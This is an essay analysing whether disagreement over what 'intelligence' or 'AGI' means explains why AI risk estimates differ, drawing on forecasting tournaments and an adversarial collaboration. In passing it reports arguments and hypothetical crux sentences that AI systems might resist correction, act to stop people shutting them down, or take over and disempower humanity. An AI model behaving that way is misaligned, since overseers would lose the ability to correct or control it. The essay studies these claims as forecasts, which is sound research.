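# Does disagreement over what "intelligence" means explain why estimates of AI risk differ?

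## What it would mean for a definition to drive a risk estimate

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers it effectively zero. Many others fall in between, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

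One proposed explanation for the differing estimates is that people mean different things by "intelligence", or by two terms that depend on it, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". AGI is roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive domains. If this explanation is right, much of the disagreement is a misunderstanding that shared definitions would remove. Otherwise, people could agree on every definition and still differ as much as before.

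An essay in *Science* by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) comes closest to stating the hypothesis. Mitchell says AI researchers tend to think of intelligence as an agent optimising for a goal or a reward. That view leads easily to the idea of a machine that optimises its own software, becomes vastly more intelligent, and pursues a badly chosen goal at humanity's expense. Most people who study human and animal minds instead see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that no single scale can measure, and many of them add that it depends on a body and a society. Mitchell thinks this difference matters for predicting what machines will do.

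In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the popularity of the term "AGI" creates what they call an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word, assume they share a goal, and never find out that they don't. Vague terms also make claims hard to refute. But they are criticizing how researchers set goals, and neither they nor Mitchell measured how much anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on a definition. That is an empirical question, and it needs to be stated more clearly before any study can answer it.

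### The families of definition

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence before settling on their own. Most of the definitions used in arguments about risk fall into four families.

**Achieving goals across environments.** Legg and Hutter's informal version, which they develop in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version gives an agent $\pi$ the score

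$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is a set of computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. The formula has no term for humans, jobs or consciousness.

This definition leads almost directly to an argument about danger. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reasons that if two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the one with the higher score will typically get its way. The inference is plausible, but it depends largely on the assumption that the goals conflict. The score measures how well an agent achieves whatever goals it has, so it can't show whether an advanced AI's goals would conflict with ours.

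**Matching or exceeding humans at tasks.** Mitchell quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect other definitions of this kind. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, while Meredith Morris and co-workers use no single threshold and instead grade systems by how well they perform and on how many tasks.

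OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 poll, used a more exact threshold. It counted AI as AGI if it could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than a human worker. This threshold requires only that automation be feasible, so AGI could exist before any employer had adopted it.

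The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." A yardstick that David Chalmers, another philosopher, offered in 2010 would make "greatly" mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held that intelligence is meaningless until someone specifies a domain of thought and action, so he thought it fruitless to argue about whether machines might surpass us in general intelligence. A person who thinks the concept is confused may give a very low risk estimate simply because they don't take the scenario seriously.

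### Verbal disputes and the method of elimination

Philosophers have a way to tell whether a dispute is about words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel went, so distinguishing the two senses settles the dispute.

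A dispute is verbal, in Chalmers's account, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means. It can also be partly verbal, with a real disagreement mixed in. To find out which, Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Bar the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that is left, over which the parties still disagree, and whose settlement would help to settle the original dispute.
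3. If such a sentence exists, the dispute has substance. If none does, it was probably verbal.

We can test whether a dispute is only about a word by restating it without that word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer would still disagree about who stabbed the victims, even if neither could use the word "murderer". But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they would still dispute without the word "planet". If the restated dispute contains another ambiguous word, we can repeat the test on that word. The main exception is for concepts so basic that no other words can express the disagreement, as in a language whose only moral word was "good", and "AGI" is hardly that basic.

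A case from AI shows how the method works. In a *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that machines already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes their standard as reasoning, learning and solving problems at levels comparable to humans. A critic might reply that AGI has plainly not arrived, since no machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

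The critic and the four commentators could debate what present systems can do without using the term "AGI". If the critic grants that these systems can reason and solve problems across many subjects about as well as people, and the commentators grant that they can't take over most paid work without supervision, then the two sides agree about the machines. Their quarrel over whether AGI is here was about what the word means.

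Suppose the same critic thinks human extinction by 2100 is far more likely than the commentators do, and we bar the word again. A replacement sentence is easy to find: "A system that could do most paid work unsupervised would sometimes resist its developers' attempts to correct it, and succeed." If they disagree about that, their dispute over risk is substantive, even though their dispute over AGI's arrival was only verbal. Finding that one dispute between two people is verbal therefore tells us rather little about whether their next one is. (The critic and the answers are invented; the commentary is real.)

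Verbal disputes can have practical consequences. Chalmers points to laws and contracts, where a lot can depend on what a word covers, and AGI may have provided an example. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it has systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition would matter a great deal to both companies, but it would not change how dangerous the systems are.

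A later book chapter, *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, finds the method helpful but objects that it doesn't explain what makes two conversations share a topic, and that it assumes speakers control what their words mean. Both objections also apply to surveys. A researcher can define AGI at the top of a questionnaire, but respondents may keep thinking about it the way they always have.

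### Words, beliefs about machines, and what counts as catastrophe

"They define it differently" can describe at least three situations, and only one of them fits the hypothesis.

Two people who seem to disagree may be using a word in different senses, as in the squirrel case, or they may share a definition but hold different beliefs about what a system that met it could do. Much of Mitchell's essay concerns beliefs of this second kind. Mitchell doubts that a machine with human-level intelligence could easily rewrite itself to become smarter, just as humans cannot easily re-engineer their own brains. Mitchell also expects greater intelligence to bring better insight into other people's intentions and the effects of one's own actions. Someone can deny both claims while using "intelligence" exactly as Mitchell does, because they are predictions about machines and can be stated without the word.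 The philosopher Miranda Vilchis draws a related distinction between disagreements about terms, about concepts and about the things themselves.

Estimates may also differ because people have different catastrophes in mind. A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a specified catastrophe by a specified date, but in public debate people often leave out the catastrophe, the date or both. In *The problem with P(doom)* (slang for the probability of doom), Harford (2026) applies the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's lesson that a forecast needs a measurable event and a deadline. Many quoted figures have neither. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50% for human extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement cited gives no time horizon. Klainerman also cites a reported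 estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because the two estimates are specified differently, subtracting one from the other would not show how much Irving and Williams disagree.

The choice of event can matter as much as the date. Some studies ask only about extinction. Others ask about existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and some include permanent human disempowerment, which people might survive. The February 2026 poll asked 59 people for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

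In a comment thread under the results, one commenter put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The commenter also mostly agreed with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction. The same person could therefore report 35% or 9%, depending on whether the question is about takeover or extinction, without changing any beliefs about AI.

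However, differences in the event being forecast do not explain every gap between estimates. Harford reports that the AI forecasters of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed at least a billion people by 2050, so the broader event with the later deadline should have the higher probability. Since it has the lower one, the difference in definitions cannot explain this gap, and the two forecasts conflict.

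A little probability theory shows where a definition of intelligence can enter. Let $C$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the arrival of AI that meets some definition, both by the same date. Then

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(C \mid \text{not } A)$$

An imaginary forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of outperforming people at most economically valuable work by 2100 and a 20% chance of becoming superintelligent by then. The forecaster also gives a 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, always by way of superintelligence. If "AGI" means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI defines it, the chance of extinction given AGI is 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. If it means superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the chance is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%, even though the forecaster's three original estimates are unchanged.

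The unconditional probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 is 4% under either definition. Changing $A$ moves probability between the terms on the right but does not change the left side. A coherent forecaster's definition of AGI therefore affects their conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event occurs, but should not affect their unconditional ones.

In practice, a definition could drive someone's unconditional risk estimate in two ways. A questionnaire that mentions superintelligence may bring to mind a scenario that one about office work would not, and someone who finds the idea of superintelligence incoherent may leave it out of their estimate altogether. Disagreement over definitions can explain why unconditional estimates differ only if at least one of these is common.

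### Three tests

One way to test whether definitions drive risk estimates is to give every participant the same description of an AI system, collect their probabilities and see how much they still disagree. The best-known attempt is a 2023 adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked from one definition of "powerful AI". A large remaining gap is strong evidence that differing definitions don't explain that group's disagreement, though the test doesn't show what does. A small gap doesn't prove that definitions caused the disagreement unless the same people were further apart before they received the shared definition. If participants are also asked to assume that the system arrives, they can no longer disagree about whether it will, so the gap could shrink because of that assumption or because of the shared definition.

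Ambiguity can also remain within a definition. Several respondents to the February 2026 poll noticed that its 90% threshold covers plumbing and haircuts as well as office work, and one said their date for AGI would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. Respondents to other surveys may have missed similar ambiguities or not reported them.

One way to test whether a definition drives risk estimates is to assign different wordings to similar people at random and compare their answers. If the estimates barely change, respondents are probably not relying on the wording that was varied. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has done something similar with the wording of the catastrophe. According to its *FAQ*, three of four versions of a question about extinction or similar outcomes produced a median answer of 5% in 2023, and the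 fourth produced 10%. That result is reassuring about the wording of the outcome, but it is only indirect evidence about "intelligence", because the four versions were not designed to vary the meaning of that word.

Comparing wordings will also miss any assumption that all of them share. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions already adopted the perspective of people who fear extinction.

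A definition can affect risk estimates without explaining why people's estimates differ. Suppose that swapping one definition for another raises everybody's estimate by five percentage points. An optimist and a pessimist who read the same questionnaire would still be as far apart as before. To explain the gap between them, one would also have to show that pessimists usually use the definition that raises estimates and optimists the other. An experiment on wording can show that definitions affect answers, but not which definitions people use when none is supplied.

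**Researchers can ask disputants what would change their minds.** A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's risk estimate, or the gap between two people's estimates. If the disputants name cruxes such as whether AI systems will resist being shut down, they are disagreeing about the world. If they can name none, and keep returning to whether some system "really" counts as intelligent, there is more reason to suspect a verbal dispute. This is the closest practical equivalent to Chalmers's method, because people have to restate their disagreement in terms of something observable. It depends on self-report, though, and people can be wrong about why they hold their opinions. It also favours questions that will be answered in the next few years, and a disagreement about the next century may not rest on any of those. Opponents sometimes do part of this on their own. For example, critics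 and defenders of the AI-risk argument agreed on a meaning for "strong AGI", then disputed whether "superintelligence" is a useful concept at all.

### The rival explanations

Factors other than the definition of intelligence could explain why one forecaster puts the risk at one in a thousand and another at one in ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes estimates as highly sensitive to assumptions about how AI will develop, how difficult alignment is and how institutions will respond.

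- *Timelines* are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of capability, and a person who expects dangerous systems only after 2100 will give a low figure for this century however dangerous they think those systems would be.
- *Agency* is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals of its own over time, as opposed to serving as a tool.
- *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.
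- *Society's response* covers what governments, companies and the public would do once trouble began, a point on which participants in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) disagreed, some of them expecting early disasters to bring in protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of the world's population.

These explanations partly overlap with the definitional one, because some definitions of intelligence also specify agency, which is one of the rival explanations. OpenAI's definition requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and Legg and Hutter's applies to agents with goals. A survey that gave respondents either definition would partly settle the question of agency for them, so if their estimates then moved closer together, the meaning of "intelligence" might have little to do with it. The definition in the 2023 adversarial collaboration requires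 only that AI exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, so participants could imagine either a very capable tool or a very capable agent.

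## The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to converge

The 2023 collaboration followed a larger study, in which people who disagreed about AI risk had months to persuade each other and mostly failed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helps to run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity that included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were experts, 32 of them in AI. The other 89 were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in past tournaments. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.)

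### How the tournament worked

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, which made them very hard to compare. "When you're starting with different definitions, disagreeing is really hard," Karger said. The organisers therefore gave participants about three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

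Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and the two groups debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw what other teams had forecast and why, and its members could update their forecasts one last time. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy (2023), who used the results in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

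The recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a competition on both accuracy and the persuasiveness of participants' written rationales. The organisers could promise prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but not 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. The method rewards people for knowing what others believe, and those people may or may not be right about the next century.

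The two main AI questions each described an outcome. In the extinction question, AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000. In the catastrophe question, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Hadshar gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
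| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, though both probabilities are tiny. The ratio is smaller for the later date, as we would expect if the groups disagree partly about when dangerous AI will arrive. But the gap in percentage points is larger for 2100, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

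The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. On one question about AI timelines, discussion seems to have pushed the AI experts further apart. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for "advanced AI" fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. But only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could account for much of the rise.

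### Could differing senses of "intelligence" explain the gap?

Neither of the main questions mentions AGI or superintelligence, or specifies how capable the AI has to be. The word "intelligence" appears only in the term "artificial intelligence". A participant who thinks of intelligence as a single scale that machines could climb indefinitely and one who thinks that idea is confused would both count AI killing everybody as a yes to the extinction question. They could still disagree about borderline cases, such as a war in which one side releases a pathogen that AI helped to design, but they would be disagreeing about what it means for AI to *cause* something.

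A definition could still affect the reasoning behind a forecast. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar compiled them. Those who gave low forecasts argued that:

- the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to pay the cost of reaching them;
- AI systems would have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space;
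- people would keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look risky.

Those who gave high forecasts answered that AI systems might act first to stop people from shutting them down or use up resources humans need, and that people would hand over critical systems to AI for efficiency. Participants on both sides could have made these arguments without the word "intelligence", so the disagreements are substantive by Chalmers's test. The prediction that AI systems might repeatedly improve themselves and become very advanced very quickly comes closest to depending on a view of intelligence. Mitchell would doubt it, but it is still a prediction about machines.

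The definitional explanation also fits poorly with the forecasts on nuclear war. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts on nuclear risk put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, against 0.07% for superforecasters. This roughly sevenfold gap is almost the same size as the one for AI, even though forecasting nuclear war doesn't require a definition of intelligence. For extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control, the two groups gave nearly identical estimates of about 0.004%.

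Karger noted that forecasters can use historical data in this last case. Perhaps the groups disagree wherever they have to rely on arguments about unprecedented events, and AI is one of several such subjects. But the tournament had only about a dozen nuclear experts, and two gaps of similar size can have different causes.

### Several definitions of AGI

The organisers did need some way to ask when advanced AI would arrive. They used two in the tournament itself and added two more in a survey afterwards, from November 2022 to February 2023. Their results, which Hadshar compares, depend heavily on the definition:

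| What has to happen | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
| One AI system passes four tests of ability | Median year 2060 | Median year 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| World GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its previous record | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

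The four tests were a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose the machine, questions across many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

The Bostrom question leaves the definition of AGI to Bostrom, so forecasters can answer it without agreeing on what AGI is. They only have to predict what he will say. Similarly, people who disagree about what a planet is can still forecast whether the International Astronomical Union will reclassify Pluto.

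But relying on Bostrom's judgment doesn't remove the ambiguity. Two participants who expected the same machines in 2050 could give different answers because one thought Bostrom's standard was lower. Participants also had to guess how his standard might change as AI improved. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the forecast for that year can hardly be about his actual judgment. Only five AI experts answered the question, so their medians are very uncertain.

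Definitions matter for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Quoted alone as "what superforecasters think about AGI", these figures would give very different impressions. Some of the variation may be noise, because the later survey didn't pay participants for accuracy or have them discuss their forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world GDP would jump by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which is incoherent because any year before 2070 is also before 2100.

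In the later survey, participants also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI, in the labour-replacing sense, had arisen by 2070. Hadshar found that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, even though both groups had been given the same definition and told to assume that AGI had arrived.

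We can use the formula for conditional probability to estimate roughly where the gap comes from. For each group, the part of the risk that runs through AGI is the chance of AGI by 2070 times the chance of extinction given AGI:

$$\text{Superforecasters: } 0.13 \times 1\% = 0.13\% \qquad \text{AI experts: } 0.20 \times 6\% = 1.2\%$$

The experts' result is about nine times the superforecasters'. Disagreement over whether AGI arrives by 2070 contributes a factor of about 1.5, and disagreement over what happens after it arrives a factor of 6. The calculation is crude. It multiplies medians, which need not combine in this way, ignores how long before 2070 each group expected AGI, and uses a conditional question that didn't require AI to be the cause of the extinction. With the deadline for extinction moved to 2200, the figures were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts, a ratio of only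 a little over two. So a good part of the disagreement seems to be about how soon after AGI a disaster would come.

### Agreement on the near future, and the 2025 results

The experts' short-term forecasts were often similar to the superforecasters'. They should have been very different if the experts were more worried because they expected much faster progress in AI. Karger's favourite example in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris is the question of when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, which the experts put at 2038 and the superforecasters at 2050. Karger also divided participants by how worried they were about AI, whatever their profession. On short-run questions, the median forecasts of the most worried third and the least worried third barely differed.

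Karger found a sharp disagreement over economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this may reflect different views of how quickly society will absorb new capabilities, which would help explain the gap on risk. That is plausible, but the 25% seems to come from only a few AI experts. In the later survey that Hadshar examined, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%.

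By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The tournament had also asked about three benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. Across these and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. Judging whether a system has performed at gold-medal level depends little on how one defines intelligence, so this was a disagreement about what machines would be able to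 do.

On green technology, though, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. In both cases they had expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, as they had with AI, where that expectation was more accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

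Short-run accuracy also didn't predict how worried participants were about long-term risk, with all the correlations close to zero. This is less surprising given Karger's finding that worried and unworried participants made similar short-run forecasts. In addition, many of the 38 questions were poor tests of skill, because they asked about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that followed their existing trends. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple prediction that nothing would change.

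More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. But the answers so far give no reason to trust one group's extinction forecasts over the other's.

### Disagreement within each group

Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the individual forecasts published by the institute, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, excluding two very low answers.

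This makes it hard to believe that the main problem is experts and superforecasters meaning different things by "intelligence", because each group should then have been fairly united. Still, the factor of 100 billion overstates the disagreement, since most of it separates people who all thought the risk was negligible. Someone who says one in a million and someone who says one in a trillion would probably agree about what to do.

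People are also bad at putting numbers on very unlikely events. In a related survey of the public, reported in the institute's working paper, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It fell below one in ten million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. The institute didn't run this experiment on the experts or the superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, so nobody knows how much of their spread comes from the answer format, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "intelligence".

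### Had the participants heard the arguments?

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, suggested a simpler reason for the failure to converge. He wrote that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was probably not enough to absorb them.

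Limited engagement may partly explain why the two groups failed to converge. The tournament covered 59 questions, so participants had to divide their attention between AI and other topics. According to the working paper, only 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 44% of experts. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, which left fewer people to argue the experts' side. Some participants complained afterwards that much of the discussion was half-hearted.

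However, unfamiliarity doesn't explain why the most active participants also held their positions, and it doesn't explain very well why the experts held theirs. Many experts knew the arguments for worrying about AI, heard the superforecasters' replies, and were just as unmoved. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. This may explain their familiarity with the arguments, and it means they may not be typical of people who work on AI.

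The superforecasters also seem to have understood where the experts stood, since Hadshar reports that they predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did. But predicting someone's forecast is much easier than understanding their reasons, and the tournament didn't test whether each side could explain the other's reasoning. In the smaller 2023 follow-up, the two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues count as moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation.

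## Forecasters who shared a definition of powerful AI and still disagreed

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Participants forecast whether AI meeting the same stated definition would arrive by 2100, so we can check whether their risk estimates differ because they expect different machines to exist.

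### Who took part

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

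The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The study is useful only for finding out why such a gap exists.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants explained their forecasts on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history. Most sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts.

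The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the most worried sceptic's final forecast of the risk was lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

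Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and about 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies to help settle their disputes, but forecasters can't run a study on the year 2100.

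### They agreed that powerful AI was coming

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed everyone about the long-term outcomes of AI. The questions were about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as developed once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that AI met this definition.

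The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, slightly above the median concerned participant's 88%.

This rules out one simple version of the definitional explanation. Suppose the sceptics' risk estimates were low because they set a higher bar for advanced AI and doubted that anything would clear it this century. They should then have become much more worried than their forecasts suggest once we assume that AI has cleared the lower, shared bar. We can check this with the formula for conditional probability. Let $C$ be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and $A$ the arrival of powerful AI by then. If AI can't cause the catastrophe without first becoming powerful AI, then

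$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(C)}{P(A)}$$

and the two groups' medians give

$$\text{Sceptics: } \frac{0.12\%}{0.90} \approx 0.13\% \qquad \text{Concerned: } \frac{20\%}{0.88} \approx 23\%$$

The concerned group's estimate was about 167 times the sceptics' before the division and about 170 times after it. The median sceptic would have needed to give powerful AI only about a 0.5% chance of existing by 2100 for disagreement about its arrival to explain the whole gap.

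One of the calculation's two assumptions is that there is no catastrophe without powerful AI. That could be wrong, since a weaker system might help someone design a pathogen, but the explanation would fail even then. If the concerned group thought catastrophe was certain in the 12% of cases where powerful AI doesn't arrive, that would account for only 12 of their 20 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 8 points by 0.88 gives about a 9% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI does arrive, which is nearly 70 times the sceptics' figure.

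The other assumption is that we can treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs. The sceptic with the median forecast for powerful AI may not be the one with the median forecast for catastrophe. This makes the exact ratio unreliable, but a gap this large would probably remain under most ways of pairing the forecasts.

We can't tell whether the definition changed anyone's mind about the risk, because the main question didn't mention powerful AI and nobody measured the participants' risk estimates before and after giving them the definition. Their agreement also covers a long period, "by 2100", so the two groups may have expected powerful AI at very different times. They certainly expected different economic effects from it. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%.

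### Does the disagreement return above the threshold?

Someone who thinks definitions explain the disagreement could reply that the threshold is too low. AI that outperforms people in just over 95% of domains may be much weaker than the superintelligence that worries the concerned group. Perhaps the groups agreed about powerful AI because the definition was clear, but again had different things in mind when they considered more advanced AI.

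The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed sharply about what would come next. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they expected to agree with a statement that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The statement also required AI's power advantage over humans to be at least as large as humans' advantage over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

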